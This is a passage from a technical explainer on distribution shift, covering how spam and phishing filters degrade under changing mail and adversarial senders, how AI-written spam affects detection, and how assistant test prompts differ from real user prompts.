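Kristian Eide's daily figures ranged from 32% to 90% spam, but they cover only one month. To estimate the variation over a year, Fawcett combined the spam in Wouters' archive with legitimate mail he had saved himself, and got weekly spam shares between 67% and 99%. Spammers and a person's correspondents act independently, so the amounts of spam and legitimate mail need not rise and fall together. In 2002, for example, many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Spammers sent mail through them,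 spam surged worldwide, and some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

Such label shift leaves the filter's error rates alone, but it changes what staff find in the quarantine folder as well as in the inbox. Suppose the shop's filter catches 98% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. If s is spam's share of all mail, then

legitimate share of blocked mail = 0.01(1 − s) / (0.01(1 − s) + 0.98s)

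| Per 1,000 messages | Spam is 90% of mail | Spam is 32% of mail |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 882 | 313.6 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 1 | 6.8 |
| Legitimate share of blocked mail | 0.11% | 2.1% |

If staff check 100 blocked messages on a day when 90% of incoming messages are spam, they have an 11% chance of finding at least one legitimate message. On a day when 32% are spam, the chance is 88%. They could easily conclude that somebody had made the filter stricter.

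The share of mail that is spam also matters inside many filters. A Bayesian filter starts from the odds that any message is spam and adjusts them based on the message's words. If 90% of its training mail was spam, the starting odds are 9 to 1. On a day when spam is 32% of mail, the correct starting odds are about 0.47 to 1. A message whose words are equally typical of spam and legitimate mail then gets a spam probability of 90% instead of the correct 32%. Fawcett concludes that no fixed starting value can be correct.

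Which of two filters is better can also depend on the share of mail that is spam. Suppose blocking a legitimate message does as much harm as letting through ten spam messages, and a rival filter catches only 90% of spam but blocks just 0.2% of legitimate mail. On the day with 90% spam, the shop's filter does 28 units of harm per 1,000 messages (18 for missed spam plus 10 for one blocked message) and the rival does 92. On the day with 32% spam, the shop's filter does about 74 and the rival about 46. If the shop tested both filters on mail from a single week, it could therefore choose the wrong one for the next.

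### Campaigns that come and go

In April 2003, sellers used spam to advertise decks of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign was large enough for the New York Times to write about, but it soon died down. Fawcett notes that few of the terms unique to it had much predictive power afterwards. A filter trained in March would have lacked these terms, and retraining it in April would have added words that were about to become useless.

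Fawcett looked for such bursts in Wouters' archive by comparing each term's frequency in a given week with its average over the year. He counted a burst if the term appeared more than four times that week and a chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.01. Besides the Nigerian scam, he found a campaign for pornographic videos in weeks 31 and 32. Testing each term in 52 weeks at a 1% threshold would produce about one false burst for every two terms, so the method gives better evidence of large surges than of small ones.

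Like the kettle complaints in the support queue, these campaigns to sell cards weren't a response to the filter, so a filter that keeps learning from recent mail should eventually catch up. Catching up is much harder when senders adapt to the filter.

### When the filter causes the drift

Fawcett describes how spammers and filters adapted to each other. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which email programs came to block. Spammers varied the subject lines, so filters began checking the message body for suspicious words. Spammers then disguised those words. Some filters reversed the disguises and counted them as further evidence of spam, and spammers padded their messages with harmless words.

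In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between spammers and filters as a mathematical game in which changes in the data depend on the classifier. They point out that ordinary methods for handling concept drift allow the data to change over time but don't allow for this dependence.

The filter in the game is naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier of the time. It treats the features of a message, such as the presence of particular words, as independent within each class and adds up the evidence:

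score(x) = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + sum of log(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)) over all features i

The filter blocks a message if its spam score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful it is to block a legitimate message or let spam through. The sender looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold, each change costs 1 unit, and delivery is worth 20 units. If each change lowers the score by 2, the sender needs three changes and makes them. If each change lowers it by only 0.25, the sender would need 24 changes, which cost more than delivery is worth.

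Write A(x) for the version that the sender actually sends. The filter then meets a new distribution of spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all original messages x for which A(x) = x′

Because A depends on the filter, the distribution of mail does too, unlike that of the playing cards. If the operator retrains the filter, the best disguise changes and the mail changes with it. If the operator switches the filter off, the sender has no reason to disguise anything.

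Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. They simulated a sender who could add or replace up to 20 words, or add up to 200 characters. They also built an "adversary-aware" filter that works out how such a sender would alter each message. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message cost ten times as much as missing spam:

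| What the sender can do | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing about a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. To imitate drift without an opponent, Dalvi and colleagues also trained filters on the mailing list and tested them on a separate email collection. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection itself. The comparison covers a single pair of datasets, but it suggests that deliberate changes can do much more damage than ordinary drift.

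The collapse is a worst case, because the simulated sender has access to every probability in the filter. The adversary-aware filter has an equally generous advantage, since it has information on how much effort each change to a message takes and assumes that the sender always makes the best move. It therefore treats a message that the ordinary filter would block as legitimate if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a spammer making the best move would have done so. This helped to reduce false positives in the experiment, but on real mail it could let through spam from senders who had not adapted.

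An attack that requires less knowledge of the filter does less damage. In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a text-message filter using only its outputs. They made small changes, invisible to a reader, to 250 spam messages in 14 languages. With up to five changes per message, the most successful method got 20% of the spam past the filter. Training on altered examples cut this to 4.8%, but the test used the same kinds of changes as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle new ones.

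Retraining a filter does not necessarily make its performance stable. Dalvi and colleagues repeated their game for several rounds, with the sender studying the latest filter each time. When the sender could only add words, the game never reached equilibrium, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. The sender added words that looked legitimate, which then appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as signs of legitimate mail. The sender then dropped those words, so they looked legitimate again in the following round. An operator who saw only the mail might mistake the swings caused by retraining for a seasonal pattern.

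Senders can also interfere with what a filter learns. Dalvi and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, but that assumption is risky for a filter that learns from public reports of spam. Li and colleagues simulated false reports designed to make a filter block harmless messages that mention a particular brand. When these reports made up 1% of the spam used for training, the filter blocked as many as 54% of such messages, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss that a shop's order confirmations were being blocked.

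Deliberate adaptation is also hard for a drift monitor to detect. Many monitors flag messages that differ from the baseline, but well-disguised spam resembles the legitimate mail already in it. The measured distance from the baseline could therefore stay flat or even fall while more spam gets through.

### Filters tested on later messages

The games and attacks show what senders could do. Researchers measure how quickly real filters become less effective by training them on old messages and testing them on newer ones.

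Li and colleagues did this with text-message spam. They collected 76,577 spam messages that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network, between 2018 and 2023, and added two older public collections from 2012 and 2015. They then trained four versions of the same BERT-based filter, each on data up to a different year. The table shows recall, the share of spam each version caught, with the later columns covering the first quarter of each year:

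| Training data up to | 2012 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99.0% | 62.6% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 97.9% | 88.7% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 98.1% | 89.5% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

The 2012 filter clearly did worse on later spam, but its age probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Its recall was higher in 2021 than in 2019. The 2015 filter was trained on newer data but did worse than the 2012 filter in every later quarter shown. The 2018 filter had lost less than a point by 2023.

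The source of the messages fits this pattern better. The 2012 and 2015 filters were trained only on the two older collections, which are in English. The later spam came from social media and included dozens of languages. The 2018 filter was the first trained on spam from those sources, and its recall on that spam was high from then on.

Recall also doesn't measure false positives, which may be a serious problem here. All the legitimate messages in the main training data came from the two older collections, so a filter could do well by treating anything that looked recent as spam. Li and colleagues found signs of this in a filter trained on all their data. When they tested it on a set that included ordinary tweets, it marked 70.8% of the harmless messages as spam. Adding ordinary tweets to the training data reduced that to 0.7%, while recall was 96.4%. The near-perfect figures for the 2018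 and 2021 filters therefore probably overstate how well they would work on a phone.

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, studied phishing web addresses instead of message text. They took about 10,000 addresses from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024, and described each address by features such as its characters, its domain and whether it redirects. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the addresses. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of phishing addresses it detected and the second is its false positive rate:

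| Trained on | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3%; 10.8% | 56.2%; 21.4% | 65.9%; 33.4% | 56.9%; 19.3% |
| 2019 | | 83.1%; 14.2% | 75.9%; 21.5% | 68.1%; 19.7% |
| 2021 | | | 78.4%; 16.9% | 68.9%; 19.7% |

Some of the decline comes from harder data, since even a filter trained and tested within the 2021 dataset detected only 78.4%. The 2016 filter scored 12.5 points lower on the 2021 data, a gap that can be attributed to its outdated training. The same gap in 2019 was 26.9 points, so on this measure the filter was less outdated after five years than after three.

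The apparent recovery in 2021 also came with many more false alarms. Subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate gives 76 points for the 2016 filter on its own data, then 35, 33 and 38 on the three later datasets. This looks like one large drop followed by a plateau, whereas gradual ageing would more likely produce a continuing decline. The four datasets came from different repositories, so the drop may reflect how people collected the addresses as well as how phishing changed.

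Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Fernando and Komninos took three other datasets, each covering one to three years, and within each they trained models on earlier addresses and tested them on later ones. The random forest detected between 93.9% and 96.5% of phishing. These periods are shorter, and another type of model detected only 60.7% on one dataset, but the results don't suggest that a filter normally loses 30 percentage points in a few years when the source stays the same.

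Newer training data improved detection on the 2024 addresses from 56.9% for the 2016 filter to 68.1% for the 2019 filter, but the rate barely changed for the 2021 filter. Fernando and Komninos also propose a correction that uses a calibration sample from another period to reverse a verdict when an address is closer to the opposite class. On the 2019 data, this raised the 2016 filter's detection rate from 56.2% to 74.3% and cut its false positive rate from 21.4% to 9.1%.

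Neither study can separate the effect of topics coming and going from that of senders deliberately adapting. To do that, researchers would need to know what senders had learned about the filters they faced, or compare senders who faced different filters.

### How much spam do language models write?

Language models have made it easy to write a polished message and reword it many times. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied emails that Barracuda, an email security company, had detected as spam or malicious between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, language models were writing at least about 51% of the spam. The figure for business email compromise, in which a targeted message typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, was about 14%.

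Spam carries no label showing whether a person or a machine wrote it, so researchers needed another way to check their AI-text detectors. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those emails that a detector attributed to a machine was a false positive.

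A small calculation shows how this helps. Let f be the share of emails the detector flags, e its false positive rate, t the share of machine-written emails it catches, and π the true machine-written share. Then

f = πt + (1 − π)e, so π = (f − e) / (t − e)

Suppose a detector flagged 1% of emails before ChatGPT and now flags 46%. If it catches every machine-written email, the true share is 45/99, or about 45%. If it catches only 90% of them, the true share is 45/89, or about 51%, so assuming a perfect catch rate gives a minimum. The method also assumes that the false positive rate from 2022 still holds in 2025, although AI-text detectors can become outdated too.

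The data also contain only emails that Barracuda had caught. If machine-written spam gets past the company's filter more often than other spam, it makes up a larger share of all spam than of caught spam. For example, if the filter catches 95% of human-written spam but only 50% of machine-written spam, a 51% share of caught spam means a 66% share of all spam. If both catch rates are above 90%, the two shares differ by at most a few percentage points.

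Machine writing seems to have changed the wording of attacks more than their tactics. Barracuda reports that the machine-written emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed about as much urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which could help them get past a filter that recognises copies of known spam. The better English also removes a warning sign that many people rely on.

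The motive for using AI is less certain. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use it to evade filters and reduce errors. The emails show rewording and better grammar, but attackers could also be rewording them to test which version attracts more clicks. That would not be adaptation in Dalvi's sense, because it isn't aimed at the filter.

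An MIT Technology Review article still cited the 51% estimate in February 2026 (Barracuda, 2026). *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report by the security company KnowBe4 in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. The two figures do not show that the share has risen, because one covers spam and the other phishing, and "signs of AI use" may be a looser test than a detector calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT.

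### Filters against machine-written phishing

In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025) tested three major email services with 63 phishing messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Teesside University, Yahoo let 10% of them through, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. The sample is small, but the gap between Yahoo and the other two is very unlikely to be due to chance.

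Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate machine-written emails, so its result is less impressive than it looks. It may have been flagging emails for their style, or for something else they had in common, more than for signs of fraud. Outlook let through all the legitimate emails and nearly all the phishing. These figures also can't show how much difference machine writing made without comparable human-written phishing sent in the same way.

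Rewording a phishing email can make it harder for a trained filter to detect. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka, 2025) cites earlier work in which a language model rephrased phishing emails. Detection accuracy was substantially lower on the rephrased emails than on the originals for Gmail's filter, two other established filters and several classical machine-learning models.

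In the broadest recent test, Chen and colleagues ran five academic and five industrial detectors on public datasets without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. If half the messages are phishing and a detector makes both kinds of error equally often, an MCC of 0.8 means it is right 90% of the time.

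Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. With balanced classes and equal error rates, that would mean accuracy fell from about 89% to 76%. The tenth detector improved slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages came from different datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of machine writing. The ageing experiments have the same weakness.

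Their controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. These used the same 1,600 phishing messages, reworded in three ways, and the method of rewording significantly changed which messages the detectors caught. No single rewording was hardest for every filter. SecureNet scored 0.74 on one reworded set and 0.46 on another, while SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, scored 0.23 on the first and 0.42 on the second.

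Detection also varied with the language model that wrote the messages, even when the prompts stayed the same. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by one model, while the XGBoost detector caught 87.8%. Yet both had an MCC of about 0.20 on that set, which suggests that XGBoost also blocked a good deal of legitimate mail. The detection rate doesn't count those mistakes, so an operator who looked only at that rate would have overrated XGBoost.

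Legitimate mail has been changing too. Chen and colleagues used another model to score each message for combinations of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. Human-written phishing scored higher than harmless human-written mail on every combination they reported. Most of these differences disappeared or slightly reversed in machine-written mail, largely because language models made harmless messages more persuasive too. For one combination, the typical score rose by 0.70 in phishing and 0.81 in harmless mail.

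This is concept shift for a filter that relies on persuasive language, and it can happen without spammers studying the filter. If the shop's suppliers start using a language model to write their emails, the filter may start blocking those emails even if phishing doesn't change.

Phishing may also be getting closer in meaning to legitimate email. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction. Machine-written phishing was more similar to legitimate email than traditional phishing was. However, the data include a phishing collection dated 2005, so the difference may partly reflect how much email has changed since then.

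Language models can also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues (2026) tested five models as detectors in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did best, detecting 97.25% of phishing in the larger of two datasets with no false positives. The models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what it was for, with no increase in false positives.

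"No false positives" is more reassuring when the test contained more legitimate emails. If a filter flagged none of 100 legitimate emails, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, three times that of the shop's filter. In an earlier test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 90 of 100 spam text messages without training on spam, but it also flagged 11 of 100 harmless ones. Their own filter, trained on recent spam and a balanced sample of harmless messages, caught 98 spam messages and flagged four harmless ones.

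## How do real prompts differ from the prompts a language model was tested on?

Before release, developers test an assistant on prompts they write themselves or take from public benchmarks and old chats. Suppose the shop's staff tested their assistant on 200 one-sentence English questions about billing, delivery and returns. In its first month, customers paste in long email threads, attach photos of receipts, write in Spanish, ask for the answer in three bullet points and change their minds halfway through. The test gives little information about how well the assistant serves these customers, even though, unlike spammers, they aren't trying to defeat the system.

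### What varies from prompt to prompt

The mix of tasks can change a lot within a year. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of the total between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the same research. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use in November 2025 but only 19% three months later, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Meanwhile, coding was moving from the chat service to the API.

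Providers sometimes change what people use a model for by releasing new features. OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, and messages about images and other media then rose to 7.8% of all messages. In Brazil and Colombia they exceeded 10%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A test set drawn from March's messages would contain too few of these messages.

Prompts also vary with the time of day, week and year. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set drawn from one working week would miss much of this variation.

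Many tests have an obvious gap in the languages they cover. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The same analysis found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, though this count is a running total and so could not fall.

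Topics also differ between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared personal conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health was a leading topic in all four. Nigerians also often used ChatGPT for creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis for religious questions and translation between Urdu and English, and Brazilians for self-reflection.

Prompts vary in form as well as subject. Some are a few words long and others several pages, and some set strict rules for the layout of the answer. Many come with files. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* distinguishes 20 kinds of attachment or reference, including spreadsheets, images, emails and meetings. It also shows how attachments can cause failures. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, received a shortened text version of each Excel workbook, which left out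 details such as formulas and filters to save space. A test with the same facts typed into the prompt would have missed the problem.

Software writes many prompts too. The shop might run a nightly program that inserts 500 product names into a template and has the model describe each product. Such prompts are uniform, and nobody is present to rephrase one that the model misinterprets. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its API followed automated patterns, in which the model does a task with little or no further human input, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Automated use still dominated the API in the company's next set of data (Anthropic, 2026).

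Published usage figures can help an operator design a test, but they can't replace the operator's own records. For example, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding product, Codex, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

### A test score is a weighted average

Like the support classifier's overall accuracy, a test score depends on the mix of messages in the test set. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 95% of simple policy questions correctly, 80% of questions with an attachment and 60% of questions that involve several orders. If the test set contains these three types in the proportions 80/15/5, the assistant scores 91%. If customers send them in the proportions 50/30/20, it answers 83.5% correctly.

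The size of the error depends on two things. Let wᵢ be the share of task i in the test, uᵢ its share in real use and sᵢ the score on it. Then

test score − score in use = sum of (wᵢ − uᵢ)sᵢ

If the assistant scores equally well in every category, the wrong weights don't affect the overall score. Otherwise, the error is at most the share of test prompts that would have to change category to match real use, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst category scores. In the shop's case, the share is 30% and the gap is 35 points, so the limit is 10.5 points, and the actual error is 7.5. These figures assume that scores within each category are the same in testing and real use, which may not be true if customers' simple questions are messier than the staff's.

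Real conversations don't automatically supply the right weights either. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection. *How2Everything* (2026) sorted both into the 23 categories that Chatterji and colleagues (2025) had used for ChatGPT. The table shows some of the larger differences:

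| Type of request | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Health, fitness and self-care | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Greetings and small talk | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |

Across all 23 categories, about 32% of WildChat's conversations would have to change category to match ChatGPT's mix. If a model's category scores ranged from 70% to 95%, its average on the two mixes could therefore differ by up to 8 points. *How2Everything* attributes the skew to the open public sites the chats came from. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says public datasets lean towards casual use. The figures for fiction and small talk fit that description, but those for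 programming and data analysis do not.

Overlooking this skew can lead to the wrong conclusion about users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. Most of this gap probably comes from the dataset rather than a national difference, because the four categories that make up practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, health and creative ideas) account for only 16.2% of WildChat as a whole.

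### Comparing prompts that nobody may read

Hundreds of millions of people use Microsoft's office software, but privacy rules prevent its developers from reading what those people ask the software's assistant. The developers had hand-made test sets but no direct way to check whether these resembled real requests. Their solution, ProxyDrift, compares descriptions of the requests instead of the text.

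After each session, a language model inside the protected system labels the request with 17 descriptors, such as its purpose, formality, urgency, emotion, subject and the expected length of the result. Software directly measures the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the type of attachment. "Could you turn this quarter's sales into a chart for tomorrow's meeting?" might become a request to create a document, with high urgency, in English, 10 to 20 words long, with a spreadsheet attached. Only these 21 descriptors leave the protected system.

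For each descriptor, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance d between its shares in real use and in the test set. A raw distance is hard to interpret, so the software also shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and finds the average distance that results. The alignment score is

alignment = 1 − d / (average d after shuffling), or 0 if this is negative

A score of 1 means the two mixes are the same, and 0 means they are no closer than chance. Suppose 60% of real requests are short, 30% medium and 10% long, while the test set has 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance between the mixes is 0.179. Shuffling can put the test set's 20% in any of the three categories, which gives distances of 0.179, 0.302 and 0.388, or 0.289 on average. The alignment is 1 − 0.179/0.289, or about 0.38. Only a fifth of the test prompts would have to change category to match the real mix,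 so two mixes can overlap substantially and still get a low score.

The formula has a weakness when real requests are spread equally over the categories. Shuffling the test set's shares then never changes the distance, so any mismatch, however small, scores 0.

ProxyDrift combines the descriptors in a weighted average. Experts weight each descriptor by its importance, and the software reduces the weight of any that largely repeats another. For example, the number of words adds little information once the number of characters is known. A descriptor keeps only 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of its weight if another descriptor already contains 90% of its information.

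Microsoft's researchers used the score to compare requests from the week of 2 to 8 April 2026 with three test sets for creating Excel files. They made this comparison before refining the descriptors into the present list of 21.

| Test set | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Hand-made set | 0.284 |
| Synthetic set, each descriptor drawn separately | 0.897 |
| Synthetic set, related descriptors drawn together | 0.917 |

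The hand-made set matched poorly on most descriptors, typically scoring below 0.40. Its developers had built it to cover the product's functions, without trying to match how often each kind of request occurred. Results for other document types were almost identical.

The assistant also did worse on synthetic requests matched to real use than on the hand-made set. A language model judged its work from 1 to 5. Average accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71 and reliability from 3.85 to 3.44, and the average fall across the judge's criteria was about 0.3. The researchers conclude that conventional testing had inflated the scores.

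That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mix of requests as the cause. The hand-made and synthetic prompts differed in who wrote them as well as in their proportions of each type of request. If the language model that wrote the synthetic prompts tended to make them harder or vaguer, scores would have fallen even with the old mix. Changing the mix alone could lower accuracy by 0.58, but even if half the requests changed category, the assistant's average score would have to differ by at least 1.2 points between its best and worst categories. Testing the assistant on synthetic prompts with the hand-made set's proportions would show how much each cause contributed.

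Microsoft was also assessing its own system, and the judge was a language model whose marks may differ from users' opinions. The alignment of 0.917 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software drew the synthetic descriptors from the same production statistics that the score checks, which nearly guaranteed a high result. The 0.284 is more informative because it doesn't have this problem.

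### Building a test set from production traffic

Some operators now use production traffic to rebuild their tests. ProxyDrift generates new test prompts every week, in four steps:

1. It labels real requests with the descriptors.
2. It counts how often each value occurs, and how often each pair of values occurs together.
3. It draws new combinations of values from these counts.
4. It gives each combination to a language model, which writes a request to fit.

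The third step is the difficult one because the software can't draw each descriptor separately without risking combinations that real users seldom want, such as a legal document in a casual tone, and 21 descriptors have far too many combinations to count. ProxyDrift therefore links the descriptors in a tree. It draws a value for one descriptor first, then draws each of the others based on the value of the descriptor it is linked to. The software chooses the links that carry the most information. For example, purpose might determine the type of document, which then determines the file format.

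Rare values need a correction because a share based on few requests might be a fluke. Suppose only 20 requests were for letters, and 14 of these (70%) were formal, compared with half of all requests. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.074, and the software uses its square root, 0.27, as the weight for the overall share. It then makes 0.73 × 70% + 0.27 × 50%, or about 65%, of its synthetic letter requests formal. If the share stayed at 70% with more data, the p-value would shrink and the software would make close to 70% of those requests formal.

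To check the fourth step, the researchers asked another language model to tell 100 real requests from 100 synthetic ones. It was right 54% of the time, not clearly better than guessing, but it labelled almost everything as human, including 84% of the synthetic requests. When given a list of typical signs of machine writing, it was right 65% of the time. Signs of a real request included typing errors, switches between languages and unexplained context. None of the 21 descriptors covers typing errors, so a test set can match real use on every descriptor and still contain fewer typing errors than real requests do.

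A test set matched to real prompts also goes out of date. The Excel comparison used requests from one week in early April, shortly before the US tax deadline, and requests in June may well be different. Updating the set weekly deals with this, but it makes scores harder to compare from week to week, because both the assistant and the test may have changed. An operator can keep a fixed set for comparing versions of the assistant and use the updated set to estimate how well the assistant serves current users.

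### Models tuned on other people's prompts

A mismatch between real prompts and the test set distorts the score, and a mismatch with the training data could make the model itself worse for new users. Seegmiller and Preum studied the second problem in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a method called LENS. They used only the first message and reply from each of 479,000 English WildChat conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024.

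The researchers split the prompts by time into 12 periods of equal size. They also grouped users by how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent per day, and divided the prompts by region, using nine places that included California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. This produced 192 pairings in which a model was trained on one set of prompts and tested on another, such as training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California.

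Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to make 81 versions. They usually trained each version on 10,000 examples, or 5,000 for the regional comparisons. They then compared each version trained on data unlike the test prompts with one trained on matching data (in this case, other prompts from California). Both answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose the better answer or declared a tie.

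The headline result is that mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons. But this is an average of very different results:

| What differed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The rates add up to slightly less than 100%. MAUVE is 1 for identical distributions, and random samples of the WildChat prompts scored 0.96.)

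Only the first row concerns drift over time, and its effect is modest. Excluding ties, the model with older data lost about 54% of comparisons. The loss rate tended to grow with the age of the data. A model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of all comparisons on prompts from the eighth and won 30%. These results may understate the effect, because the matching model was trained on the earlier periods as well as the current one.

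A loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. If a judge scored every answer from one model 8.1 out of 10 and every answer from the other 8.0, the second model could lose every comparison, although customers would hardly notice the difference. So the 88% doesn't mean that a model fails 88% of the time in a new region, or that its quality falls by 88%.

Even as relative results, the figures for user groups and regions are surprisingly high. Excluding ties, the mismatched model lost 98% or 99% of the time, although both models started from the same base and learned from the same kind of OpenAI replies. The measured difference in prompts doesn't explain this. Prompts from different user groups had slightly more similar MAUVE scores than prompts from different time periods, yet the loss rate for user groups was twice as high.

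Repeated templates are one possible explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but among the prompts they read by hand, they found several variations of one template from heavy users, which asked for a short reply to a message. A model trained on some of these variations has an advantage on the rest. Repeated templates can't be the whole explanation, however. For user groups, the standard deviation of loss rates across pairings was only about 4 points. A quarter of those pairings tested the models on people who sent few prompts, and with so little variation, the average loss rate for that quarter must still have been roughly 80% or more.

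Prompts in other languages could have a similar effect on the regional results. The study was meant to cover only English, but one of its examples from Paris is in French. The effect is again probably limited, because 20 of the 72 regional pairings involved two US states, and by the same reasoning these must also have had an average loss rate of roughly 80% or more.

More seriously, the matching model may have seen other prompts from the same people. The study kept each prompt from appearing in both the training and test data, but it doesn't describe separating users in the same way. A few people could have written most of the prompts from one region. Two of the Pennsylvania examples ask for scripts about college sport, and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, which suggests that this may have happened. If so, the matching model would have learned the habits of particular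 people, and its advantage over the other model would be weak evidence about Pennsylvania as a whole. Putting all of each person's prompts in either the training data or the test data would test this explanation.

The results also may not apply to large general assistants. Developers train these on far more varied data, so few user groups or regions are entirely missing from it. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but the models tested covered a narrow range of sizes. The finding is most relevant to an operator who fine-tunes a small model on one group's conversations and then offers it to another group, as the shop might do if it expanded from Michigan to France.

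Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. The later prompts tended to be longer and give more formatting instructions, while the earlier ones were more casual. But they deliberately compared the most typical training prompts with the least typical new ones, so the pairs exaggerate the usual difference.

### Long conversations

LENS used only the first message of each conversation, and many tests do the same. Real conversations can be much longer. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the company's tool for office work, took 13 rounds of messages and replies.

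Later messages in a conversation differ from anything in a single-message test because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. If one of those replies contains a mistake, the next may build on it. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of going wrong in each round and never recovers. A single-message test would show 98% success, but only 0.98¹³, or about 77%, of conversations would get through 13 rounds without going wrong.

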